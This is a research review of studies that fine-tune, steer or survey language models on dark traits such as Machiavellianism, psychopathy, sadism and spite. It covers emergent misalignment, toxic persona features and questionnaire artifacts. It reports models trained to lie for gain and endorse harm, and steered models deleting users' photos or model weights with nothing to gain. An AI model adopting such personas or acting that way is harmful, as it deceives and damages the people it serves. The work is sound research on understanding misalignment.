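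The scores have the same problem with variation as the SD3 scores. The standard deviation after psychopathy training was 1.68, which would fit an even split between scores of about 1.2 and 4.6, so some models may have become thoroughly sadistic while others kept almost their original score. Answering style may also affect the scores, since *Empathy*, a systematic review of empathy questionnaires, describes a study that could fit the questionnaire's structure only by adding separate factors for positively and negatively worded items.

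Affective dissonance is also hard to distinguish from ordinary coldness. *Empathy and mentalization as mediators between childhood maltreatment and social decision-making* (Benoit, Maheux and colleagues, 2026) reports that it correlated .83 with affective resonance, the tendency to share other people's feelings, in 327 adults. Affective resonance also fell in Lulla and colleagues' dark models, so some of their apparent sadism could be a lack of sympathy.

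The same study links affective dissonance to spite in people. Participants who reported more joy at others' pain were more likely to spend their own points to punish a partner who had cooperated (the correlation with the reverse-scored measure was −.42). Such punishment fits the strict definition of spite because both players lose. Lulla and colleagues did not give their models a choice like this.

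### Harmful choices and lies

The trained models differed more in their choices than in their SD3 scores. Lulla and colleagues gave the models 20 moral dilemmas in which they could endorse a harmful act. In half, the harm served a greater good, such as hurting one person to save several. In the other half it did not, so both utilitarians, who judge acts by their results, and people who follow moral rules would reject the act.

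The models also played a game in which they sent messages to another player. In three trials, a lie would earn the model more and the other player less. In another three, telling the truth would help the other player and reduce the model's earnings little or not at all.

| Training | Endorsed harm for a greater good | Endorsed harm without one | Selfish lies, out of 3 | Helpful truths, out of 3 |
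|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.6% | 22.3% | 1.03 | 2.41 |
| Machiavellianism | 71.2% | 54.0% | 1.43 | 2.23 |
| Narcissism | 67.5% | 40.3% | 1.62 | 1.81 |
| Psychopathy | 70.6% | 50.2% | 1.53 | 2.02 |

Machiavellian training had the largest effect on harm and the smallest effect on lying, while narcissism training had the opposite pattern. This is evidence against a single dark factor, because if the trainings differed only in how dark they made the models, the darkest models should have shown the largest effect on every test. The narcissistic models also rated themselves better at understanding other people's emotions (4.16, compared with 3.62 for untrained models), while the Machiavellian models' self-ratings did not change.

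The differences in lying are small, however. The narcissistic models told on average 0.19 more lies out of three than the Machiavellian ones, with standard deviations around 0.8. The difference in helpful truths is larger, but the statistical effect of training on that measure was the weakest in the experiment.

The trials in which honesty helps the other player come closest to testing spite. When the model loses nothing by telling the truth, withholding it harms the other player for no gain. The narcissistic models withheld the truth most often in these trials, and the Machiavellian models, which had reported the most joy at other people's pain, did so least often. But the published totals also include trials in which the model lost a little by being honest, where a merely selfish model would lie too.

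### The comparison with people

Lulla and colleagues compared the models with 318 adults, aged 19 to 77, who took the SD3, the empathy questionnaire and a longer series of tests that included gambling games. The researchers used a form of regression that drops predictors that add little, and tested how well it predicted each trait in people whose data they had not used to fit it.

Affective dissonance was the only measure that clearly predicted all three Dark Triad traits, most strongly psychopathy. This supports the view that enjoying other people's suffering, or at least not minding it, is close to the core of the triad. Lulla and colleagues also report that affective dissonance was the most central point connecting the traits in a network analysis, but in their figures affective resonance ranks first (1.21), followed by psychopathy (1.07) and affective dissonance (1.00).

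The human results support the models' trait differences less well than the researchers suggest. In people, Machiavellianism was associated with endorsing harm for a greater good (a coefficient of .13) but hardly at all with endorsing harm that served no such purpose (.01). The three kinds of trained model, however, were almost identical on dilemmas where harm served a greater good and differed mainly on those where it did not. Selfish lying significantly predicted narcissism in people, and the narcissistic models lied most, so these two results agree. But the regression for narcissism predicted new people's scores worse than guessing the average for everyone (*R*² = −.09, compared with .54 for psychopathy).

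One similarity between the human and model results is better supported. In the human sample, Machiavellianism and psychopathy were more closely related to each other than to narcissism, and training the models on either trait gave them much the same profile. The relationship seems stronger in the models, although correlations between people and changes in a trained model are different kinds of evidence.

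### Emergent misalignment

Training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour can make it behave badly in unrelated situations, which researchers call emergent misalignment. In the original experiments, models trained to write insecure computer code began to give harmful answers on other subjects. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes a control in which the researchers presented nearly identical code as material for a security course. The wider misbehaviour largely disappeared, apparently because the model had responded to the intention behind the code.

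Owain Evans, director of the research organisation TruthfulAI, thinks such training sometimes changes which character the model takes itself to be playing, according to Qureshi's summary of an interview. Several experiments fit this account. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) found that different narrow datasets produced misalignment by activating internal features for misaligned characters, above all one for a "toxic persona". *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* traced the effects of four unrelated kinds of harmful training to one set of features the model already had. Blocking these features during training reduced broad misalignment from 27.7% to zero.

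This would explain why scores on the dark scales rise together, and it fits CLR's account of latent personas. A model that learns to agree that honesty is for fools may infer that it is playing a villain and take on a villain's other traits. Training on narcissism or psychopathy could lead it to the same character. Lulla and colleagues favour this kind of explanation, but they could not test it in most of their models because they had no access to the internals. Their training data are also openly dark, so the spread from one dark trait to another is less surprising than the spread from insecure code to general malice.

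The connection with fictional villains is plausible but incomplete. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) searched a million web documents for text related to the features behind emergent misalignment and found recurring stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning models on those documents did not reliably make them misaligned, but fine-tuning on questions and answers written from the same content did. Perhaps a model has to answer as a character, not just read about one, before it adopts the role. Lulla and colleagues' training examples were also questions and answers.

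A model's description of itself may also be a poor guide to the character it has adopted. Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, trained one model on six kinds of harmful data. Some of the versions that behaved harmfully described themselves as misaligned, while others still described themselves as aligned. A questionnaire would not detect the change in the second group.

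### Training models to be spiteful

Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026) studied 24 traits in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*. These included spite, narcissism, power-seeking and punitiveness, but not sadism or psychopathy. The researchers trained three models on one trait at a time, using 50 example answers per trait, and then measured all 24. Another model scored the trained models' answers to varied questions from 0 to 100, so the results don't depend on the models' ratings of themselves.

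Spite training made the models more willing to help with harmful requests (+1.2), more punitive (+0.65) and more power-seeking (+0.43), in standard deviations of a transformed score. But spite changed little when the models were trained on narcissism (−0.05), acquiring resources (−0.17) or power-seeking (+0.12). Predictions based on correlations between human traits had put these three effects at +0.3 to +0.6.

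If a single dark factor rose under any dark training, spite should have risen in all three cases. Narcissism's lack of effect is the easiest to reconcile with the human research, because much of narcissism lies outside the D factor. The other two results are harder to explain, since people who seek power or resources at others' expense would normally score high on D. More surprisingly, training models to reason in terms of virtue ethics, which judges actions by the character they express, raised spite by 0.56, so a model can evidently become more spiteful without first becoming generally dark.

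Across all the traits and methods, the average effect on an untrained trait was about a quarter of the effect on the trained one. This is not directly comparable with the much higher figure of 88% in Lulla and colleagues' results. Many of Hunter and colleagues' 24 traits are largely unrelated, such as spite and a taste for aesthetics. Hunter and colleagues also removed or rewrote questions whose example answers scored on several traits, which makes separation more likely.

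Hunter and colleagues included a control that Lulla and colleagues did not. They trained copies of the models on data that expressed no particular trait, and some scores changed anyway. One model, Qwen3.5-9B, became slightly more willing to help with harmful requests after this neutral training (+0.15), though the average increase after training on the other traits was larger (+0.56). Part of the large effect of spite training on harmful requests may therefore be a common effect of fine-tuning, whatever the trait. Hunter and colleagues also ran each training only once and acknowledge that their example answers never expressed a single trait cleanly.

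## Personas induced by steering a model's internal features

The fine-tuning results don't show whether the three kinds of dark training changed the same thing inside the models. Steering is better suited to that question, because researchers choose which part of a model's activations to strengthen and then see which scores change.

Berg and Lulla steered Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct towards the Dark Triad in general. Its psychopathy score rose much more than its other SD3 scores, and it became more callous than cruel. By contrast, a short Machiavellian prompt raised most of the dark scores close to the maximum.

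### How feature steering works

A model's activations are lists of numbers in which many concepts overlap. Researchers train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to break each list down into a few "features" from a dictionary of many thousands. Ideally, each feature corresponds to one concept, such as flattery. Researchers can add more of a chosen feature while the model answers.

To find dark features, Berg and Lulla had the model respond to 140 statements from Dark Triad questionnaires in two roles. The dark character manipulated people, felt entitled to special treatment and exploited others without remorse, so it combined all three traits. The prosocial character valued honesty, cooperation and empathy. The researchers then looked for the features whose activity differed most between the two sets of answers. The contrast was useful only when the model explained its views in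 two or three sentences, not when it just stated agreement or disagreement.

They chose the top three features, labelled "manipulation and control", "disregard for societal expectations" and "acting without consequences". They set the strength at 0.4 after trying several settings on two of the tests they later reported, which favours large effects. When they added five features at that strength, the model failed to give a usable answer to nine of 12 questions.

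### More callous than cruel

The researchers ran each condition five times. Besides the SD3 and the ACME empathy questionnaire, they used 12 short scenarios they wrote about everyday misconduct, scored from 1 to 5, and moral dilemmas like those in the fine-tuning experiment. High affective dissonance here means more enjoyment of harm.

| Condition | SD3 | Callousness | Affective dissonance | Scenarios | Endorsed harm without a greater good |
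|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 2.56 | 1.77 | 1.25 | 1.38 | 20% |
| Dark features, strength 0.2 | 2.72 | 2.53 | 1.47 | 1.60 | 18% |
| Dark features, strength 0.4 | 3.31 | 3.73 | 2.33 | 2.15 | 48% |
| Dark features reduced (−0.4) | 2.51 | 2.10 | 1.17 | 1.33 | 40% |
| Machiavellian prompt | 4.66 | 5.00 | 4.42 | 4.83 | 40% |

At the higher steering strength, psychopathy scores rose by 1.35 points, Machiavellianism by 0.56 and narcissism by 0.36. In standard deviations of human scores, psychopathy rose by about 2.2 but narcissism by only 0.7.

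Some of the difference may come from where the scores started. Psychopathy rose from 1.65 to 3.00, the middle of the scale. Fitz and colleagues found that just asking for an average personality raised psychopathy by almost a point, and steering may have weakened the model's usual denials in the same way. Weaker denials would hardly affect the other two scales, which started at about 3, yet both rose. If steering made the model agree more with every statement, that would also raise psychopathy most and narcissism least, but it probably wouldn't explain why the model's score for caring about other people fell from 5.00 to 4.00.

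The ACME results bear more directly on the difference between psychopathy and sadism. Callousness, or disregard for other people's feelings, rose by 1.96 points, while affective dissonance, or enjoyment of their suffering, rose by 1.08. On average, the steered model leaned towards the callous answers but still against the sadistic ones. At the lower strength, the rises were 0.76 and 0.22, a wider gap in relative terms. This would be expected if the features made the model indifferent to suffering first and only later inclined to enjoy it. Alternatively, the callousness items may be easier to agree with.

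Berg and Lulla emphasise a different result, that the steered model could still read emotions but cared less about them, as people high in the Dark Triad tend to. Their evidence is a self-rating that fell from 3.92 to 3.50, which doesn't support their description of the model as having "an enhanced understanding of others' emotions". Nobody tested whether the model could recognise an emotion.

Reducing the dark features lowered Machiavellianism to 2.64 and psychopathy to 1.43 but raised narcissism to 3.47, slightly higher than when those features were increased. If a single factor drove all three scales, they should have moved in the same direction. The result fits evidence from humans that narcissism is the least typical member of the dark triad, though it comes from one model and the researchers call it an anomaly.

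### What one Machiavellian prompt brought with it

For comparison, Berg and Lulla told the unsteered model that it was "a deeply Machiavellian person" who manipulates others for personal gain and sees the world as an arena where only the cunning survive. The prompt did not mention recklessness, vanity or pleasure in pain.

The resulting SD3 score of 4.66 is the average of three subscales with a maximum of 5 each, so no subscale score can be below 3 × 4.66 − 10 = 3.98. The persona was therefore at least moderately narcissistic and psychopathic as well as Machiavellian. GPT-5.2's Machiavellian persona, whose description never named the trait, scored 4.89 on Machiavellianism but only 3.00 on each of the other two subscales.

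Affective dissonance rose from 1.25 to 4.42, although a schemer who harms people for profit has no particular reason to enjoy their pain. Competitiveness could explain some of the rise, because Siamro and Jordan classified only five of the subscale's 12 items as sadism, and a ruthless competitor might well agree with the other seven. But a mean of 4.42 is a total of 53 points. Even if the persona gave the maximum answer of 5 to those seven items, its answers to the five sadism items would have to total 18, an average of 3.6, so it must have leaned towards agreeing with them.

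This is the clearest case of inducing one named trait and also getting sadistic answers. The label "Machiavellian" probably contributed, as labels seem to have done in Lee and colleagues' experiment. Callousness had reached the maximum, so testing whether callousness rises before sadism, as it did under steering, would require a milder version of the prompt.

### Whether the dark features are separate components

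Berg and Lulla conclude that antisocial tendencies in this model consist of separable components rather than one factor. They base this mainly on the results of steering with each feature alone.

| Feature strengthened | Scenarios | Endorsed harm without a greater good | Endorsed harm for a greater good |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.38 | 20% | 20% |
| Manipulation and control | 1.57 | 30% | 36% |
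| Disregard for societal expectations | 1.72 | 20% | 30% |
| Acting without consequences | 1.70 | 36% | 50% |
| All three | 2.15 | 48% | 50% |

The profiles differ. The manipulation feature made the model more exploitative in the scenarios without making it more aggressive or callous. The feature for acting without consequences had the widest effects. It made the model more inclined to ignore bullying and retaliate for an insult, and willing to hide a sexually transmitted disease from a partner. According to Berg and Lulla, the feature for disregarding expectations strengthened the model's endorsement of harms it already accepted but did not add new ones. That is hard to reconcile with the table, where the model's rate of endorsing harm for a greater good rises from 20% to 30% with this feature.

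The dilemma results are weak evidence for distinct components, because reducing the dark features also raised the two harm rates, to 40% and 36%. Only one of the six single-feature rates is higher than the matching rate when the dark features were reduced. Steering any feature may be enough to change the model's answers to these dilemmas. Strengthening unrelated features would have tested this, but Berg and Lulla report no such control. The scenarios are more informative, since reducing the dark features barely changed the scenario score.

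They also claim that the features work synergistically, with a combined effect on the scenarios greater than the sum of the separate effects. But the separate rises of 0.19, 0.34 and 0.32 add up to 0.85, which is more than the combined rise of 0.77. Two scenarios changed much more under combined steering, but the combined condition also altered the activations more, so those answers may just need stronger steering to change.

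The main difficulty is that the features came from one contrast between a generally dark character and a generally kind one. They may be three parts of one dark character, but they are not Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy, and none has a label that suggests spite or sadism. A single dark disposition could easily include both manipulation and contempt for rules. Berg and Lulla also report no SD3 or ACME scores for the single-feature versions, so readers cannot compare how each feature affects each scale.

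Feature labels can be inaccurate. In *The Pain Axis*, Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026) examined sparse autoencoder features in three models, including Llama 3.3 70B, and found that those labelled "pain and suffering" often encoded something else. Berg and Lulla found a similar problem when they chose features by label. Strengthening features called "threats", "narcissistic" and "Machiavellian concepts" raised the SD3 to 2.96 but left the scenario score at 1.33. They infer that such features change only a model's self-reports. However, endorsement of harm without a greater good rose to 46% on the dilemmas, almost as much as with their preferred features.

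### Exploitation and deception

Berg and Lulla's most distinctive claim is that exploitation and deception are separate in the model. Part of their evidence is a message game, like the one in the fine-tuning experiment, in which the model recommends one of two options to another player. The model made the same choices in every condition, including under the Machiavellian prompt, so the game may not have been able to detect differences in deception. When the researchers swapped the payoffs of the two options, the model still recommended the same option. It apparently wasn't using the payoffs, in which case its answers can't show whether it would lie for gain.

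Two of the 12 scenarios also concern deception, one about letting a colleague take the blame for something and the other about hiding a car's defect from a buyer. Both stayed at the minimum score of 1 under steering. The Machiavellian prompt can raise scores on these items, because that persona averaged 4.83 and the highest possible average with both items at 1 is 52/12 = 4.33, assuming it answered every item.

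There is therefore some evidence that steering did not affect these two forms of dishonesty. But the steered model became more willing to let a profitable misunderstanding continue (from 2.00 to 3.60) and to conceal the disease from a partner. Berg and Lulla count letting the misunderstanding continue as exploitation, although many people would call it deceptive.

### The "evil" direction

Researchers can also steer a model without a sparse autoencoder. Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced a widely used method in *Persona Vectors* (2025), which Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Steering at the Source*, describe. For a trait such as evil, it uses five pairs of prompts, one of each pair inducing the trait and the other suppressing it, and 20 questions. The researchers average the model's activations over its answers under each kind of prompt and subtract one average from the other:

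evil direction = mean activation (evil prompts) − mean activation (opposite prompts)

Adding a multiple of this direction to the activations makes the model's answers more evil. The direction contains whatever distinguished the two sets of answers, so a prompt that combines several dark motives produces a direction that combines them too.

*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) adapts the method to models without chat training. One of its prompts describes Alex, who wants others to suffer and takes satisfaction in the pain he causes. His opposite is an ethical man who helps people. The paper's definition of evil also includes manipulation, and its example of an evil answer, keeping the cash from a neighbour's lost wallet and returning the wallet empty, shows ordinary selfishness without sadism or spite.

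They sorted the evil answers by motive, using four categories from the psychologist Roy Baumeister: harm as a means to an end, retaliation for wounded pride, harm in the name of an ideal, and sadism. Harm as a means to an end was the most common. They also extracted separate evil directions from character descriptions, dialogue and short stories. Each direction made the model more evil, but the cosine similarity between any two was below 0.5, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no overlap.

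Unrelated directions in a model with thousands of dimensions normally have a similarity close to 0, so these directions have something in common. But they produced different mixtures of motives. In OLMo-3, the dialogue direction rarely led to sadism, while in Apertus-8B it led to more sadism than the other directions did. "Evil" in these models is evidently not one fixed quantity, although some of the difference between the directions may reflect the style of dialogue or stories instead of the kind of evil.

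It is less clear whether steering towards evil also changes other traits. Moskvoretskii and colleagues found that the directions for evil and impoliteness developed in parallel during training, and suggest that the two are intertwined. Izawa and colleagues found that three attention heads, small components that move information between words, were responsible for evil in each of two models. The same heads produced humorous, passionate and helpless personas. Since even evil and humour share these heads, finding that spite and sadism use the same components would be poor evidence for a dark factor.

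### Directions for sadism and spite

In *Psychological Steering of Large Language Models*, Blas, Jia and Ferrara (2026) come closest to identifying separate directions for dark traits. They derived directions for each Dark Tetrad trait in 14 models. For each trait, they generated 500 first-person statements expressing it and 500 expressing its opposite, then took the difference between the two sets' average activations.

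Blas and colleagues demonstrate the sadism direction with an essay about the film *Finding Nemo*. Partway through, Nemo's devoted father Marlin becomes a manipulator who relishes the suffering of others. The example shows that the direction can produce sadistic content, but they did not measure whether it also raised psychopathy, narcissism or Machiavellianism. They measured effects on other traits only for the Big Five, where steering one trait usually changed others too. Fewer than half of the relationships they tested matched the predictions of a standard theory of human personality.

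They also trained classifiers to recognise each trait in text, with accuracies between 90.5% and 99%. Each classifier distinguished a trait from its opposite, so the one for sadism could score well by detecting general nastiness. Directions for all four traits are already available, so the missing experiment would only require steering the model along each direction and giving it all four SD4 scales each time.

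Contrasting sadism with callousness, vengefulness and recklessness instead of with kindness would give a better sadism direction. Tagliabue and colleagues isolated pain this way, by comparing painful situations with controls that each shared one property with pain, such as fear or bodily sensation, and removing the main patterns of variation in the controls. The resulting direction separated pain from the controls in all 25 models they tested. If the same procedure failed for sadism, that would suggest the model hardly distinguishes it from other dark traits.

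However, a direction that isolates one trait may steer the model weakly. *Activation-Space Personality Steering* (2025), a study of how personality directions overlap, found that forcing the directions to be independent made steering much less effective. Much of the steering effect apparently comes from what the traits have in common.

Searches of this literature found no comparable direction for spite, but Tagliabue and colleagues observed behaviour that resembles spite. They steered Qwen 2.5 models along the pain direction and offered them buttons that would delete a user's photos, another model's weights or the model's own weights. The steered models pressed these buttons in 51% to 94% of trials, compared with 0% to 5% without steering, even when they got nothing in return. When the 32-billion-parameter model had to choose between a harmful and a harmless deletion, it chose the harmful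 one 94% of the time.

Harming someone for no gain fits the broad definition of spite. But the steered models mostly wrote about worthlessness and failure, and Tagliabue and colleagues think steering disrupted the models' avoidance of harm. A model can therefore make a spiteful choice without having a spiteful persona, so an experiment on spite would also have to test whether the model aims to make the victim lose.

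### Distance from the Assistant

Steering might raise all the dark scores together because it moves a model away from its usual character, rather than towards evil. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) extracted directions for 240 traits in three models, including the Llama model that Berg and Lulla steered. The main dimension on which the directions differed ran from conscientious, methodical and calm to flippant, mercurial and bitter. Lu and colleagues interpret this dimension as similarity to the default Assistant, the helpful character that developers train a model to play.

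The Assistant rejects most statements about exploiting or hurting people. A model that has moved away from this character may reject them less firmly, even if it has only become irreverent or theatrical. In Llama, the roles least like the Assistant included a narcissist but also a fool and a procrastinator. Berg and Lulla's method removes some of this effect because it compares two characters other than the default Assistant. But their kind and honest character was much closer to the Assistant than their dark one.

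Some evidence also points to a broad dimension of hostility. *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs* (2026) analysed 385 trait directions and found that the largest component, with 37% of the variation, concerned intellectual refinement and competence. The second-largest, with 22%, separated warm and prosocial traits from hostile and withdrawn ones. Spite, sadism and psychopathy would presumably all lie on the hostile side, but the analysis covers personality as a whole and doesn't establish how far apart they are.

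Steering Llama away from the Assistant without adding any dark features would help separate the two explanations. If this raised callousness by a point and left affective dissonance unchanged, the loss of the Assistant's usual restraint could explain about half of the rise in callousness under Berg and Lulla's steering, but the rise in sadistic enjoyment would need another cause.

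## Factor analysis of models' questionnaire answers

Researchers can look for something like the D factor in language models by giving the dark scales to many models, or to one model many times, and seeing which answers vary together. Peereboom, Schwabe and Kleinberg (2024), in *Cognitive Phantoms in LLMs Through the Lens of Latent Variables*, tried this with scales for sadism and psychopathy and found no usable factor structure in the models' answers to the dark scales. Later work suggests that much of the variation between models comes from how they use the response options, and that this variation can look like a common trait.

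### What counts as a subject

A factor analysis needs a table with a row for each subject and a column for each item. In human research, each row is a person. With language models, a row could be a model, a single run of a model or a persona, and the choice can completely change the result.

Suppose three models average 1, 2 and 3 on a sadism scale and have the same averages on a psychopathy scale. Individual runs vary around these averages with a variance of 0.25, independently on each scale. The variance between the models' averages is 0.67. The correlation between sadism and psychopathy is then:

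- 0 across the runs of any one model
- 1 across the three averages
- 0.67/(0.67 + 0.25) = .73 across all the runs pooled together

The same answers could suggest two unrelated traits or a single one, depending on whether the factor analysis compares runs of one model or different models. Runs of one model show which answers vary together by chance, while different models show which traits go together after different kinds of training. Comparing models or personas is therefore closer to the human research on the dark factor (D) than comparing runs. Models are not fully independent subjects either, since several may come from the same developer or share training data.

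Peereboom and colleagues discuss whether a model resembles a population or an individual. Because a model learns from the writing of many people, each run might be like sampling a new person. But if the model is more like one average person, 400 runs are like asking that person the same questions 400 times, which can't validate a questionnaire.

### An early test with a sadism scale

Peereboom and colleagues treated each model as a population. They collected 401 responses from each of three OpenAI models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4-Turbo) and compared them with answers from 365 British adults. They varied the temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are, between 0 and 1 across the runs.

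The models answered a 60-item HEXACO questionnaire and the Dark Side of Humanity Scale, whose 42 items cover "successful psychopathy", "grandiose entitlement", "sadistic cruelty" and "entitlement rage". The dark scale came out in December 2021, after the training data for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 ended, so they could not have memorised it.

The researchers could not run a factor analysis on any model's answers about dark traits. GPT-4-Turbo's answers to some items never changed between runs. On sadistic cruelty, it chose "not at all like me" for each of the eight items all 401 times. Without variation in the answers, factor analysis can't show whether sadism and psychopathy are distinct.

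GPT-3.5's and GPT-4's answers did vary, but they failed a standard check, the KMO index. This index compares the correlations between items with the correlations that remain between each pair after accounting for all the other items. If one factor drives every item, little correlation should remain, and the index will be close to 1. Peereboom and colleagues required at least 0.6, which the human answers reached.

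They conclude that the models' dark answers had no underlying factor at all, which is a little too strong. Both models passed another check showing that the items were not all unrelated, and some items were almost completely predictable from the others. Small clusters of near-identical answers could produce this combination. The result is still evidence against one broad dark factor across the runs.

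The correlations with Honesty-Humility, the HEXACO dimension that some psychologists equate with the opposite of the dark core, are also revealing.

| Dark scale | People | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | GPT-4-Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successful psychopathy | −.57 | .41 | −.24 | −.02 |
| Grandiose entitlement | −.50 | .41 | −.22 | −.13 |
| Sadistic cruelty | −.33 | .40 | −.22 | – |
| Entitlement rage | −.37 | .41 | −.23 | −.11 |

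In people, psychopathy was more closely related to dishonesty than sadism was. In GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, all four scales had almost the same correlation with honesty, as if something had shifted them together. In GPT-3.5, the runs with darker answers also had higher self-reported honesty and humility, so whatever shifted the scales wasn't a dark disposition in the human sense.

The correlations in the table come from runs at mixed temperatures, which may partly explain them. GPT-4 usually gives virtuous answers, so more randomness would tend to raise its dark scores and lower its honesty score, producing weak negative correlations like these. However, Peereboom and colleagues repeated their HEXACO factor analysis at ten fixed temperatures and still found no sensible structure.

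The HEXACO results suggest another explanation, because the models' answers grouped by the direction of the question instead of its subject. In both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the largest factor consisted almost entirely of reverse-scored items from different traits. The human answers formed seven factors that mostly matched the content of the questions, although the standard six-factor model fitted them only moderately well.

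A researcher who looked only at average scores would have missed all of this, and might have called GPT-3.5 unusually sadistic because it scored higher than people did on sadistic cruelty.

### How much variation comes from response habits

In *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026) measured this effect by treating each of 56 models as one subject. They gave every model a 300-item Big Five questionnaire, one item per conversation, and compared the answers with those of 20,993 people. They also used 24 measures of risk-taking, but none of dark traits.

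Their method relies on pairs of opposite statements. "I worry about things" is an ordinary neuroticism item, and "I keep my cool" is a reversed one. On a scale from 1 to 5, the model of the answers is:

ordinary item = trait + habit + error

reversed item = (6 − trait) + habit + error

The trait moves answers to ordinary and reversed items in opposite directions, while a habit of choosing high or low numbers moves them in the same direction. Suppose a model averages 4 on both kinds of neuroticism item. Half the difference between the averages is zero, so its trait score is the neutral 3. Half their sum is 4, one point above the midpoint, so its habit score is +1. The same model would score 4 for neuroticism on a questionnaire with only ordinary items and 2 on one with only reversed items.

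Under this model, the habit's share of the variance between subjects is (1 + *r*)/2, where *r* is the correlation between the two averages across many subjects. For neuroticism, the correlation was −.82 in people and +.68 in language models, so the habit accounts for 9% of the variance between people and 84% of the variance between models. Across all five traits, the shares were 9–16% in people and 81–90% in models. Excluding the five models that gave the same answer to every item only lowers the models' range to about 78–87%.

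The habit can make a poor measure look reliable, because researchers often judge a scale by its internal consistency, or how strongly its items correlate with one another. *Evaluating Large Language Models with Psychometrics* (2024) gave models the SD3 and found that the consistency of their dark answers varied from model to model. Meyer and colleagues' results suggest that even high consistency would be weak evidence that a scale is good. On measures with few or no reversed items, the average correlation between items was .61, which would normally indicate an excellent scale. On balanced measures it fell to about zero. Across their 29 measures, the more reversed items a measure had, the less consistent models' answers appeared (*r* = −.95). This relationship was much weaker in people (*r* = −.41).

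### How a habit could imitate the Dark Triad

These results are a problem for the SD3, because its three scales have different numbers of reversed items. Reversed items partly cancel the habit, so a scale on which a proportion *p* of the items is reversed gives:

score = trait + (1 − 2*p*) × habit

The habit therefore affects Machiavellianism (no reversed items) at full strength, psychopathy (two of nine) at 5/9 strength and narcissism (three of nine) at 1/3 strength. Suppose the three traits are unrelated, and the habit accounts for 85% of the combined variance of trait and habit, near the middle of Meyer and colleagues' range. Ignoring error, the SD3 scales would still correlate as follows.

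| Pair of scales | Correlation caused by the habit |
|---|---|
| Machiavellianism and psychopathy | .74 |
| Machiavellianism and narcissism | .57 |
| Psychopathy and narcissism | .50 |

A factor analysis would find a strong common factor here, with Machiavellianism and psychopathy closest together and narcissism further away. This is roughly the human pattern, so a researcher could easily mistake it for a successful replication. The calculation assumes that each model has the same habit on all three scales, which is plausible for a single questionnaire because Meyer and colleagues found that the habits were most stable within the same inventory.

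The 81–90% figure is for models in their normal state and shouldn't be extended to induced personas without checking. It is a share of the differences between models, so it depends on how much their traits differ. If the variance is 0.85 for the habit and 0.15 for the trait, the habit's share is 85%, but if dark prompts raise the trait variance to 2, that share falls to 30%. Meyer and colleagues acknowledge that prompts and steering can create such variation in traits.

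More capable models also have weaker answering habits, though size made little difference among the open models. On a measure of these habits, people averaged 0.09, the ten proprietary models 0.23 and the open models 0.48. Some models favoured high answers and others low ones, so a general tendency to agree with users can't explain the results.

### Social desirability is a different problem

Balancing ordinary and reversed items can't correct for a tendency to give answers that look good, in models or in people. This tendency moves answers to the two kinds of item in opposite directions, so Meyer and colleagues' method treats it as part of the trait. If some models have learned to make a good impression more thoroughly than others, their scores will differ on every dark scale.

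In *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements*, Tosato, Helbling and colleagues gave the SD3 and a Big Five questionnaire to open models of many sizes. Larger models scored lower on all three Dark Triad traits, so a sample of small and large models would show a common factor. But larger models also scored lower on neuroticism and higher on openness, conscientiousness, extraversion and agreeableness. Being anxious or introverted harms nobody, so the pattern looks more like a generally favourable self-description than a lack of malice.

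In *Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?*, Fedorinina, Fattakhova and colleagues (2026) gave 22 models 11 inventories in Russian, including the SD3 and a hostility questionnaire. One inventory had a "lie scale", meant to detect people who present themselves as implausibly good, and 18 of the 22 models had elevated scores on it. Popa and colleagues found that models can also change the impression they give when they have a reason to look bad.

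A bias toward answers that look good doesn't explain everything, because most of Fedorinina and colleagues' models also had elevated hostility scores, particularly for suspicion and indirect aggression. The prompt may have contributed by telling each model that it was a human taking a psychological test. When the researchers asked the models to explain their answers, many described simulating a typical, emotionally balanced person. These explanations may not reflect how the models chose their answers, but the prompt did assign them a human persona, and a typical person admits to some resentment.

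Qwen3 scored highest on both aggression and Machiavellianism, as one would expect if both came from one dark disposition, but a single model is weak evidence. Fedorinina and colleagues do not carry out a factor analysis or report how the three SD3 scales correlated across the models.

### Sadism in a wider profile

In *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling*, Shao, Tao and colleagues (2026) included the SSIS, a sadism scale, among seven questionnaires. They tested nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Kimi-K2, five times each in Chinese and in English. Unlike Fedorinina and colleagues, they told the models to answer as AI systems and not to role-play.

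Most models scored low on sadism. Fewer than 3.4% of the sadism answers were missing, so refusals don't explain the low scores. About a quarter or more of the extraversion answers were missing, apparently because it is harder to say whether an AI system is outgoing than to deny that it is cruel.

Shao and colleagues also calculated correlations among 20 dimensions and plotted them as a network, but did not print the correlations or the sadism scores. They describe prosocial and emotionally stable traits as contrasting with a group that included social dominance, moral disengagement and harmful intent. This contrast could equally reflect a common dark factor or a difference between desirable and undesirable answers. The questionnaires included no spite or psychopathy scale, so the network can't show whether sadism is distinct from either.

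The sample is also small, because the network's 90 rows, one for each run in each language, come from only nine models. With nine independent subjects, a correlation has to reach about .67 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, compared with about .21 for 90. If nearly all the models have low sadism scores, one or two exceptions could produce most of a correlation. The raw answers are public, so anyone could recalculate the sadism correlations from the nine model averages.

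### The stability of the scores

Shao and colleagues' scores were stable enough for a classifier to pick the right model out of nine 81–83% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. But this doesn't prove that the scores measure traits. Meyer and colleagues found that response habits are stable too, so the classifier could have recognised models by their preference for certain numbers rather than their attitude to cruelty.

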